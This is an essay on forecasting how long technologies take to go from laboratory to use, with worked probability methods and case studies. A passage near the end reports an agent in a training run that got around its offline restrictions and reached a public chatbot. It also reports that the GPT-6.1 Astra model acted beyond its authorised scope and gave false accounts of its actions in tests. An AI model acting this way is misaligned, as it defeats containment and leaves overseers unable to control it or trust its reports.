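The best predictor of human testing was a link to industry. When a company employed one of the scientists who wrote the article, the finding moved into clinical experiments about eight times as fast (interval 3 to 19). *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis 2006), a later summary, gives the figure as ten times. Companies may speed up testing, or they may be good at picking findings that were going to succeed anyway, but the link is useful to a forecaster in either case.

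The size of the laboratory effect may be less useful than one would hope. Ioannidis also cites a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. Those that went on to human testing had protected the animals' brains about as well as the rest.

These figures are for medicine, where a company has to prove that its product is safe inside the human body. The 5% would be badly wrong for a new chatbot feature. The same study design can be used in other fields, but few people have done so, which is why the share of results that become products is usually harder to find than the time they take.

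### Unfinished cases distort the times

Time to success is harder to measure than it seems because some projects are always still running. In a group of ten projects, for example, two finish after five years. Four others started only seven years ago and are still running. The remaining four started earlier, and one of them finishes in year 12. The three finished projects took a median of five years, so a study that ignored the unfinished ones would report that such projects take about five years.

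The usual correction, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each project only for the years it was under observation. After year 5, eight of the ten projects, or 80%, are unfinished. The four young projects leave the count at year 7 because their later outcomes are unknown. In year 12, three of the four still under observation, or 75%, remain unfinished. Multiplying the two percentages gives 60% unfinished, so an estimated 40% of projects finish within 12 years, and the median time is longer than 12 years, not five. The method assumes that unfinished projects are still active, so any that a company has abandoned should be counted as failures.

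A growing market causes a subtler problem. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) measured how long 13 technologies took to get from invention to widespread use, deliberately leaving out failures. Invention usually meant the first laboratory test. Widespread use meant reaching 20% of the highest number ever in use in an early market or, for power stations, 20% of the highest capacity. Many of these markets hadn't peaked, so the researchers used the latest figure instead.

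On that measure the car took 69 years in the United States, from 1885 to 1954, when the country passed a fifth of the 258 million household vehicles it had in 2014. The same calculation done in 1929, when about 23 million cars were registered, would have given 32 years, because the country already had a fifth of that number in 1917. Young technologies therefore tend to look faster than they will later. The study counts LED lights as taking 24 years, although they had not yet reached the threshold and made up only 0.6% of bulbs in British homes in 2016. If they end up taking more than 39 years, the median for all 13 technologies will rise from 32 years to 39.

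### From first demonstration to use

The aeronautics figures below come from interviews that Peisen and others conducted with NASA staff in the 1990s. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reprints the data, which cover 19 technologies and follow 12 of them to level 9. The medians and ranges are calculated from that reprint. The sample again contains only successes, and the interviewers smoothed over dates that people had forgotten.

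A new chip technology can take decades to get from the laboratory to volume production. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a very short wavelength to print very fine circuits. Hiroo Kinoshita's group at the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first projected images in 1986, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began volume production with it in 2019. The FinFET is a transistor with a raised channel that leaks less current. Digh Hisamoto's group at Hitachi described an early version in 1989, and Intel put the design into volume production in 2011.

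| Technology | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ways of generating electricity (Gross and colleagues) | Invention | 20% of peak capacity | Median 43 years, range 39–55 |
| 9 consumer and energy-using products (same study) | Invention | 20% of peak number in use | Median 27 years, range 20–69 |
| 12 aeronautical technologies (El-Khoury and Kenley) | TRL 1 | TRL 9 | Median 14 years, range 3–47 |
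| The same 12 | TRL 4 | TRL 9 | Median 10 years, range 2–42 |
| The same 12 | TRL 6 | TRL 9 | Median 5 years, range 1–19 |
| EUV lithography | First projected images, 1986 | Volume production, 2019 | 33 years |
| FinFET transistors | First working device, 1989 | Volume production, 2011 | 22 years |

The measured time from laboratory to product can depend more on the chosen start and end points than on the technology. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954 and had a panel outdoors powering telephone lines in Georgia a year later. Germany's grid-connected solar capacity didn't reach a fifth of its peak until 2009, 55 years after that first cell and about 130 years after scientists learned of the underlying effect in the late 1870s. Solar can therefore correctly be said to have taken one, 55 or about 130 years, so anyone quoting a figure has to state the start and end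 points.

Projections need the same care. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) reports an International Energy Agency estimate that a handful of new energy technologies will take between 18 and more than 100 years to get from a first prototype to 1% of the market in the leading country. These technologies haven't reached that share yet, so the figures are forecasts and aren't evidence of how long the process takes.

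In the aeronautics data, the technologies that succeeded did so a median of about ten years after a laboratory demonstration at level 4. The range is so wide that the median is a poor prediction for any one technology. The slowest was the tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swivel between vertical and forward flight, which took 22 years just to get from level 5 to level 6. The fastest was a system for managing aircraft on the ground at airports.

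Rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't indicate rapid progress later. El-Khoury and Kenley found that technologies that moved quickly from level 2 to 3 nearly always moved quickly from 3 to 4 (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). But the time spent on each step after level 6 had almost no relation to the time spent on the early steps. They suggest this is because, around level 6, a technology often passes from researchers to the people who build operational systems. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only 12 cases, but it is a reason not to assume that a technology will keep its laboratory pace through to deployment.

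*It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012) compared the aeronautical technologies with ones for making surplus nuclear material safe, and concluded that the two groups took very similar times. This is weaker evidence that the times hold across fields than it sounds, because the nuclear projects had used a different maturity scale, and the researchers compared 33 ways of converting it partly by how well the converted times matched NASA's. They also tested only the steps between levels 5 and 7.

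### How far schedules slip

Developers' plans also provide dates, but these are usually too early. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared planned and actual durations for 28 NASA programmes. They calculated each programme's readiness level by averaging the levels of its parts, weighted by cost, and rounding down. The last column of the table shows how long a five-year plan would take with the average overrun.

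| Readiness at the start | Average overrun | A five-year plan becomes |
|---|---|---|
| TRL 4 | 78% | 8.9 years |
| TRL 5 | 57% | 7.9 years |
| TRL 6 | 20% | 6.0 years |
| TRL 7 | 19% | 6.0 years |
| TRL 8 | 7% | 5.4 years |

The big improvement comes between levels 5 and 6, when a team first has a representative prototype. Individual programmes varied widely. At every level at least one finished almost on time, and the worst overruns were roughly two and a half times the average.

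Dubos and colleagues fitted a smooth curve that accounts for 94% of the variation among the five averages, not among the 28 programmes. El-Khoury and Kenley report that when the risk analyst Edmund Conrow repeated the calculations in the later journal version and corrected for the small number of data points, he got 52% for one curve and 2% for the other. A forecaster can reasonably add more time to a plan that starts at level 4 than to one that starts at level 7, but shouldn't treat 78% as a precise correction.

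### Software, and the falling price of a puzzle

Software can move much faster. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and by October 2019 Google was using a transformer called BERT in its search engine. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting protein shapes in late 2020, and the company released the code in July 2021. In both cases the users already had computers and an internet connection, and one company could deliver the new version to all of them.

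The ARC-AGI-1 test shows how quickly the price of a demonstrated ability can fall. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, try a preview of its o3 model. The preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle it scored 87.5%, and ARC Prize later put the cost at about $4,500 a puzzle. Other estimates ranged from $3,000 to $30,000 because OpenAI hadn't set a price.

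The o3 that customers could buy in April 2025 was a different model from the preview tested in December. It used less computing power, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and, according to ARC Prize, it had not trained on the test's practice puzzles, unlike the preview. It scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one, both below the December result.

The wait was about a year. In December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64 a puzzle. In early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%. No business would have paid the preview's price of thousands of dollars a puzzle, but that was a poor reason to dismiss it, because the price soon fell.

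The drop from $4,500 to $0.52 is a factor of nearly 9,000, but much of it comes from starting at the preview's more expensive setting. The preview's last 12 percentage points took 172 times as much computing as the first 76. Measured from the cheaper setting, the price fell by a factor of 50 while the score rose by 22 points. That is still a far bigger improvement than cheaper chips could explain in little more than a year.

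The case is much weaker evidence about useful work. Unlike most jobs, the puzzles are small and self-contained, with one right answer that a program can check. Once the test was famous, every developer also had a reason to get better at it. A forecaster can use the case as evidence that a costly software demonstration may become cheap within a year or two, but would need other evidence that somebody needs it.

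### Will AI shorten the delays?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI adoption will stay slow. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building products on it, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Better models speed up the first stage, but the last depends on training, trust, law and reorganising work. They compare AI to electric motors, which did little for factories for decades because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous.

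One reply is that people have taken up chatbots quickly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39% of working-age American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20% after two years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of these people used it only occasionally, and cite the same economists' estimate that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

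Each side is right by its own measure. If the measure is the number of users, and 90% of adults will eventually use chatbots, the threshold under Gross and colleagues' definition is a fifth of that, or 18%. Americans had passed 18% by August 2024, seven years after the transformer. The LCD television, the fastest of the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied, took 20 years. If the measure is working hours, and AI will eventually assist half of them, the threshold is 10%, and usage in 2024 was well short of it. Nobody knows the eventual peak in either case, so both answers could change, as the car's did.

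Energy researchers have had a similar argument. Gross and colleagues describe Benjamin Sovacool's examples of fast change, which include nuclear power in France and better cooking stoves in China. Arnulf Grubler and others replied that fast cases mostly involve a new technology replacing an older one, or one that had already matured in another market. The table has few cases, but they lean the same way. Products that replaced something familiar took a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for products that needed a new market.

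By that reasoning, AI should spread quickly where it takes over a step in an existing process. The software company in He and colleagues' study had AI reviewing most of its code changes within about a year, because it already had a review system and could reverse a bad change. Driverless cars fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better, since 25 years passed between the 1995 motorway trip and driverless rides for the general public.

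The other reply is that AI will speed up research itself. If AI had made every technology in Gross and colleagues' list ten times faster to develop, but had not changed the time from market launch to widespread use, the median total time would have fallen from 32 years to about 20. The reduction is much less than tenfold because about half the time came after launch. The car would still have taken 48 years, since Americans had to become rich enough to buy one.

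Faster research would matter more where engineering took up most of the time. EUV machines needed a far brighter light source, nearly perfect mirrors and masks without defects. The Dutch company ASML took 13 years to get from its first research machines in 2006 to a customer's volume production. An AI that sped up that work could have saved many of those years, although engineers would still have had to build and test each version. In medicine, better predictions might raise the success rate by helping funders avoid findings that would fail, even if trials took as long as before.

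Some who expect rapid change make the stronger claim that AI will help with its own adoption. Capable agents could connect themselves to a company's old systems, write the training material and do the reorganising. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also argue in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals in cautious fields were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. The table can't settle the claim, because no technology in it could help with its own adoption, but it does make the claim easier to test. If AI does speed its own adoption, the time between a model's release and its routine use inside ordinary companies should shrink with each generation of models.

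### Choosing a reference class by what remains to be done

A forecaster can find better comparisons by listing the work that remains before people can use a technology, then looking for past cases that had the same work ahead of them. Forecasters often choose comparisons by subject instead, comparing a chemistry robot with other robots and an AI chip with other AI products.

| What remains | Past cases | Starting estimate |
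|---|---|---|
| Release software for computers people already have | o3, AlphaFold 2, BERT | A few months to about two years |
| Make a new chip design with an existing process | Google's first TPU | 15 months from design to deployment |
| Build a new factory for a proven process | TSMC's first plant in Arizona, announced in 2020 | Four to five years |
| Turn a laboratory prototype into dependable equipment | Aeronautics from TRL 4 | About ten years if it succeeds, with a range of 2 to 42 |
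| Develop a new manufacturing process | FinFETs, EUV lithography | 20 to 35 years from the first demonstration |
| Win approval for a new drug | Drugs entering human trials | About ten years, and most fail |

The last row uses figures from BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, which estimated from trials between 2011 and 2020 that 7.9% of drugs entering human testing win approval, after an average of 10.5 years. Several of the other rows are based on one or two cases that are famous because they succeeded, so they can give a rough idea of how long success takes but not how likely it is.

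The total time to deployment is the sum of the steps that must happen in sequence, with any group of parallel steps counted as long as its slowest member. If a device needs two more years of engineering and a factory that takes four years to build, the wait is six years if the owner holds off building until the design is finished, and four if the owner starts now and risks the money. The chance that all the steps succeed is the product of their individual chances, as it is for a long protocol.

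Estimates should also account for how far a technology has already developed. Lightmatter's optical processor need not take the 33 years that EUV took, because its chips already come from commercial factories. For the same reason, the estimate for a prototype at level 6 should start from the five-year median rather than the ten-year one. A product that fits into an existing routine should get a shorter estimate than one that requires customers to reorganise.

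A single announcement can contain several products that need different amounts of further work, as in the reaction-finding project by Google and Molecule.one. Other chemists can try the reaction as soon as they have the recipe. The planning software could reach customers within months if its makers release it. The robotic laboratory, at about level 4, is comparable to the aeronautical equipment, which took about ten years from that stage when it succeeded, though a company that buys standard robots and keeps a chemist on hand could get to a product much sooner. A medicine made with the reaction would still need human trials, so the speed of the original search would hardly affect when it reached patients.

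## Turning the evidence into a capability forecast

Nobody can score the prediction that "autonomous laboratories are near", because both "autonomous" and "near" can mean several things. A forecaster should write down what would count as success before choosing a probability.

### Writing a question that has an answer

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" A press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger could each count as expanding, and the three would come months apart. The prediction about laboratories is even vaguer, and on some readings the AutoDNA laboratory in Shanghai already fulfills it.

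A better version has a date, a number of independent users, a run length and a limit on interventions:

> By 31 December 2029, will at least five organisations other than the developers' each have run the same design of autonomous molecular-biology laboratory for 30 days in a row, on experiments they chose, with no more than two interventions a day?

Looser wording can turn a small probability into a near certainty, even if the forecaster's beliefs about the technology stay the same. The probabilities in the table and all the inputs to the worked forecast below are illustrative.

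| Wording | Chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Developers report an autonomous molecular-biology laboratory | Has already happened |
| At least one company buys one | 50% |
| Five outside organisations each run one for 30 days, within the intervention limit | 11% |
| Autonomous laboratories do most of the world's molecular biology | Under 1% |

An enthusiast thinking of the first row and a sceptic thinking of the last could argue for years without disagreeing about a single fact.

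Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for users of a public forecasting site, recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A clairvoyant who could see the future should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. The draft question wouldn't pass yet, because a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as an intervention or an outside organisation. It needs some fine print:

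- A planned restocking visit counts as one intervention, however many bottles the technician replaces.
- The 30 days start again if the laboratory stands idle for more than 24 hours.
- An organisation doesn't count if it owns part of the developer or employs anyone who built the system.
- The software must use earlier results to choose at least half of the later experiments.

The last condition rules out what *Best practices for question writing* lists as a trivial pathway, a way for the answer to be yes without the development the forecaster cares about. Without this condition, five companies with ordinary pipetting robots might be enough for a yes.

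Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would "regularly" sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter. Naming the wrong source of evidence can also spoil a question, as in the article's example of a North Korean missile launch. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the official answer was no.

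The laboratory question could fail in the same way, since companies rarely publish logs of every time a technician had to step in. If the published evidence is too thin, three specialists named in advance could decide from customers' records. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, so this one suits a company's or funder's own planning better than a public site.

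### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that developers have reported a laboratory like AutoDNA, and that a second institute has built the same system and repeated the main result. A forecaster can split the question into four steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the steps before it have succeeded:

1. Result: the system really does complete experiments from a request, as the two groups say. 0.9.
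2. Reliability: the design can run for 30 days in other people's hands within the intervention limit. 0.6.
3. Manufacture: a supplier builds enough systems for five outside organisations, and they want them. 0.5.
4. Date: the five organisations finish their runs by the end of 2029. 0.4.

The chance that all four succeed is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.108, or about 11%. Since none of the inputs is a measurement, the next step is to vary them.

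| Step | Low | Central | High | Forecast if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10% to 11% |
| Reliability | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7% to 14% |
| Manufacture | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6% to 15% |
| Date | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5% to 16% |
| All four | 2% | 11% | 32% | |

The range of 2% to 32% is wide because it is calculated as if the forecaster had made all four errors in the same direction. The last column is more useful for deciding what to investigate. Proving the result beyond doubt would raise the forecast only to 12%, whereas learning about suppliers and schedules could halve the forecast or raise it by half. Public arguments about a demonstration tend to concentrate on the first step, which has the least remaining uncertainty in this example.

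Multiplying the estimates can easily produce a forecast that is too low. Forecasters often forget that each estimate assumes success at the earlier steps. They might put manufacture at 0.3 because most laboratory systems never reach a supplier, but many of those systems failed because they were unreliable. Among reliable systems the figure might be 0.5, and using 0.3 instead would cut the forecast from 11% to 6%. Adding steps also lowers the forecast. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, so listing more and more obstacles can make almost anything look unlikely, even if each one will probably be overcome.

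The calculation also covers only one design, although success with any design would count. If three teams had separate designs, each with an independent 11% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.892³, or 29%. The chance would be lower if the designs shared a weakness, such as a robot arm that no team can keep calibrated.

### Updating on a report and a replication

The first two inputs multiply to 54%, and a forecaster can check that figure by another route. Start with the chance, before anyone has reported a result, that a design of this kind can run reliably in other people's hands. Suppose it is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

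new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose developers with a sound design would produce a convincing demonstration 80% of the time, and developers with an unsound one 40% of the time. Their report then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds that the design is sound from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability from 10% to 18%. An independent replication is harder to get by luck or special care. If it would succeed 60% of the time for a sound design and 12% of the time for an unsound one, its likelihood ratio is 5, which raises the odds to 10:9 and the probability to 53%.

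Multiplying 53% by the inputs for manufacture and date gives 11% again. Without the replication, the same calculation gives about 4%. The close match at 11% depends on these illustrative numbers, and two careful estimates will usually differ. If they differ a lot, at least one input needs rechecking.

The two routes use the same evidence, so a forecaster has to choose one or compare their results. Applying one after the other counts the evidence twice. For example, a forecaster might set the first two inputs at 0.9 and 0.6 because of the report and the replication, which gives a product of 54%. Multiplying the odds by 2 and by 5 would then raise that to 92%, and the whole forecast would rise from 11% to 18% without any new evidence.

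Double counting is harder to spot when the evidence is already in the starting estimate. For example, the figure of 5% for promising medical findings that reached licensed use came from a study of articles in leading journals, so raising it because a new finding appeared in Nature would count the journal twice. Five news articles that rely on one press release are also just one piece of evidence. A replication should get a lower ratio if the second group borrowed the developers' equipment or engineers, because the same hidden help could explain both successes.

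Selective publication lowers the first ratio. Suppose the developers can attempt their demonstration three times and publish if any attempt works. With a sound design they can publish 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³), and with an unsound one 78.4% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3, and the report raises the probability from 10% to only 12%. The replication then raises it to 41%, instead of the earlier 53%. The same arithmetic applies if 20 groups try once each and only the successful ones publish. Developers can restore the value of their report by announcing the number of attempts beforehand or by reporting how many they made.

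### Turning a delay into a date

The input of 0.4 for the date needs a source too. Past cases supply a typical delay, but a forecast needs the chance that this delay will be shorter than some number of years. One convenient way to calculate that is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. It suits delays because they can't be negative and a few of them are very long. The chance of finishing within t years is:

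P = Φ(ln(t / median) / spread)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. A spread of 0.8 means about two thirds of delays fall within a factor of 2.2 of the median, and 95% within a factor of 4.8. For a median of ten years, the 95% range is about 2 to 48 years, close to the 2 to 42 years that successful aeronautical technologies took after a laboratory demonstration.

With a median of ten years, the chance of finishing within three years is Φ(ln(3/10)/0.8) = Φ(−1.5), or about 7%. With a median of two years, it is about 69%. The last column of the table multiplies each chance by the product of the other three inputs (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27).

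| Median delay | Chance within three years | Whole forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 69% | 19% |
| 3.7 years | 40% | 11% |
| 5 years | 26% | 7% |
| 10 years | 7% | 2% |

The central forecast therefore assumes a median of 3.7 years. That is optimistic for new equipment but reasonable if the laboratory consists of standard robots and the remaining work is mostly software. A sceptic who expects ten years and an enthusiast who expects two can see that they disagree about what kind of work remains, and can investigate it.

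In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that many bad predictions come from applying the speed of one process to another. He says a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, after which improvements may arrive every six months. Deployment at scale, in his account, typically takes 20 years or more, even for software. That looks too long for chatbots, given how quickly Americans took them up, but his warning holds for the worked forecast, because a planning model that improves twice a year doesn't halve the time a supplier needs to deliver and install five laboratories.

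The estimate should also change as time passes. Suppose the median is ten years and five have passed without success. If success is certain eventually, the chance that it comes within the next three years has risen from 7% at the start to 24% now. But the wait is weak evidence that the project will never succeed. With the inputs above, the chance of eventual success would fall from 27% to 23%. A forecaster who moves the predicted date back by a year every year, and changes nothing else, ignores both effects.

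### When the laboratory result is the capability

The forecast includes the steps for manufacture and adoption because the question is about customers. For some other questions, the capability matters as soon as the developer has it. An AI model that can break into computer networks can cause damage before it is made into a product, and it may not need to be reliable. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts would be useless as a product, but it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

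An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how a model can affect the outside world before it is released. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in a training run, which was supposed to work offline, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Because this kind of risk begins before release, a forecast of it has to start from what exists inside the laboratory and how well the staff contain it.

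OpenAI says the model in that incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra, although the two stories appeared within days of each other. The company had planned to release Astra, the successor to its flagship, in October, but shelved the release in late September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that observers had expected a major improvement in working without human help.

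OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's behaviour. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission or gave a false account of its actions. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* also reports Jain as saying that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks.

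A forecaster who took the missing release as proof that OpenAI couldn't build a more capable model would therefore have been wrong. The evidence that the model was more capable is still limited. It comes from the company, most of the coverage repeats one Wall Street Journal report, and the press accounts omit benchmark scores. The shelving also counts against a forecast of deployable technology, because customers can't rely on an agent that misreports its own work.

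The absence of a product is stronger evidence of inability for some developers than for others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has built a certain model, and a 90% chance that it would release such a model by a given date. If the date passes with no release, the chance that the model exists falls to 9%. If the company would hold the model back half the time, because of safety tests or limited computing power, the chance falls only to 33%. Developers paused or withheld several systems in 2026, so a missing release is now weaker evidence of inability.

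### The LK-99 markets

Forecasters can test their judgement against past cases, which include both overestimates and underestimates. In late July 2023, researchers in South Korea claimed in two preprints that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor, carrying electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Within days, other groups were posting their own attempts to reproduce the result, Chemistry World reported at the time.

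People also bet on the outcome in prediction markets, where demand sets the price of a share. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* explains that the price reflects how likely traders collectively believe the outcome is. On 31 July, Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* reported that two very large markets were within one percentage point of each other, and took this as a sign that they were working. The price on the real-money sites Polymarket and Kalshi later peaked in the 40s to 50s. By 28 August it was between 5% and 10%, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) concluded that the markets had followed media hype rather than expert opinion.

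The outcome alone doesn't show that 45% was a bad forecast, because events with a 45% chance usually don't happen. Who made the bets is better evidence. On Manifold, which uses play money, the largest bets against LK-99 came from superforecasters and people at the top of the site's rankings, while the largest bets in favour came from people with no such record. The best physicists the author knew were also very sceptical. Traders on both sites were reading the same posts, so taking reassurance from the agreement between the two markets was another case of counting the same evidence twice.

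Less than a year earlier, Nature had retracted another group's claim of room-temperature superconductivity at very high pressure. A forecaster who used that history to set a low base rate, then waited for a replication, would have given a probability well below the market's.

Part of the disagreement came from how the questions were worded. Metaculus' *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published* (2023) had a deadline of 4 August and a forecast of 52%, and the answer was yes. A yes required only that somebody publish an attempt, so a reader who took 52% as the chance that LK-99 worked would have been badly wrong. In Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery*, the forecast was 10% and the answer was no. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users' raw probabilities were much like everyone else's apart from this stricter criterion,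 so the lower figure doesn't prove that they had better judgement. Metaculus' *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023) closed at 0.1%, but by then forecasters had had 17 months to watch.

Even the word "replicate" was ambiguous in the Manifold market *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025* (2023). Its creator had to add a comment saying that traders were interested in superconductivity, not in whether another group would get the same doubtful data.

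Even a 10% chance of a room-temperature superconductor was worth some laboratory time, and trying to make LK-99 was cheap. Physics World's *LK-99* features Ross Colman of Charles University in the Czech Republic, whose group tried to repeat the result and shared its work publicly throughout. The attempt failed, but publishing it helped everyone else because forecasters could see failures as well as successes.

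### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year, and some give separate dates for different stages. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, for example, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

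In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well after eight years and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. He had predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. People called him a pessimist for it, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%. No one had demonstrated the kind of household robot he forecast climbing even a single step in a cluttered home. He also lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars by executives and others in the industry. By his count, none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true.

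He was sometimes too sceptical. He did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase its use of the Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years. He also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He now says that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early.

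In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks doesn't count Waymo as a plain miss, because remote staff help the cars and the choice of stopping points is still limited. He puts it in a special category for cases in which companies deliver something that looks like the original promise but relies on people. The category describes the technology reasonably well, but it is a generous way to score his own forecast. The 2018 wording set no limit on remote help, so an outside judge could easily have ruled against him. In the same review, he relaxes the condition for another prediction, that driverless taxis won't reach 50 major American cities before 2028. He now accepts services with remote help and still expects to be right.

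"No earlier than" predictions also have a built-in advantage, because they count as correct even if the event comes decades after the stated year or never happens. They are good protection against hype but of little use for estimating when something will happen. Because they have no probabilities attached, nobody can check whether Brooks was as confident as he should have been. Even with probabilities, the check would require many resolved questions. By a standard statistical calculation, it takes roughly 140 to distinguish a forecaster whose "60%" events happen 60% of the time from one whose "60%" events happen 70% of the time.

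### Experts and benchmarks

Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021, in which forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Progress was much faster than they expected, and they underestimated it again in the follow-up contest for 2023. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, machine-learning researchers thought AI would need years to write a high-school history essay.

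The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error more recently. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer questions repeatedly over three years. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

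It is less clear whom to trust instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. But Steinhardt, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, ranked the AI experts in one large tournament above its superforecasters, and ranked himself and the combined forecast from Metaculus above both. His ranking covers only a few benchmarks over two years, so it isn't a good basis for preferring one profession.

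The error is not universal either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and fairly close on two more. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI's author suspects that some forecasters set aside the existing trend because the test looked hard. A forecaster who doubled every prediction of progress to correct for the earlier misses would have done badly on four of these five benchmarks.

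Survey wording can mislead here, as it did with LK-99. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after a commentator pointed out that it had misinterpreted the answers to one question. Respondents had to predict the panel's later judgement rather than give their own probability that something would happen. Comparisons over time are also uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys about human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 in a few years. The new date could reflect what researchers had learned, or an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away.

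In these records, forecasters tended to expect software to reach test scores later than it did and physical products to arrive sooner than they did, with exceptions such as Falcon 9. That is a reason to expect the planning software in the worked forecast to improve quickly, and to be careful with the inputs for manufacture and date.

### Signs to set in advance

A forecaster should write down what evidence would change the estimate, and by how much, before that evidence arrives. Otherwise the forecaster will be tempted to accept good results and explain away bad ones. Each event on the list should have a date by which it is expected, because its failure to happen by then is also evidence.

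Today's forecast must equal the average of the later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a supplier will deliver laboratories to three outside customers by the end of 2027, and that this would raise the forecast from 11% to 25%. If the deliveries don't happen, the forecast must fall to about 5%, since 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5% is 11%. Someone who would raise the forecast after the deliveries but not lower it if they don't happen should already have a higher forecast.

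The table applies this rule to four signs, each considered separately. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Sign, by the end of 2027 | Chance of seeing it | Forecast if seen | Forecast if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier delivers to three outside customers | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| An outside institute publishes a full log of a 30-day run within the intervention limit | 40% | 18% | 6% |
| An outside group reports that it can't get through a week without the developers' engineers | 30% | 3% | 14% |
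| The developers publish another demonstration in their own laboratory | 90% | 11% | 9% |

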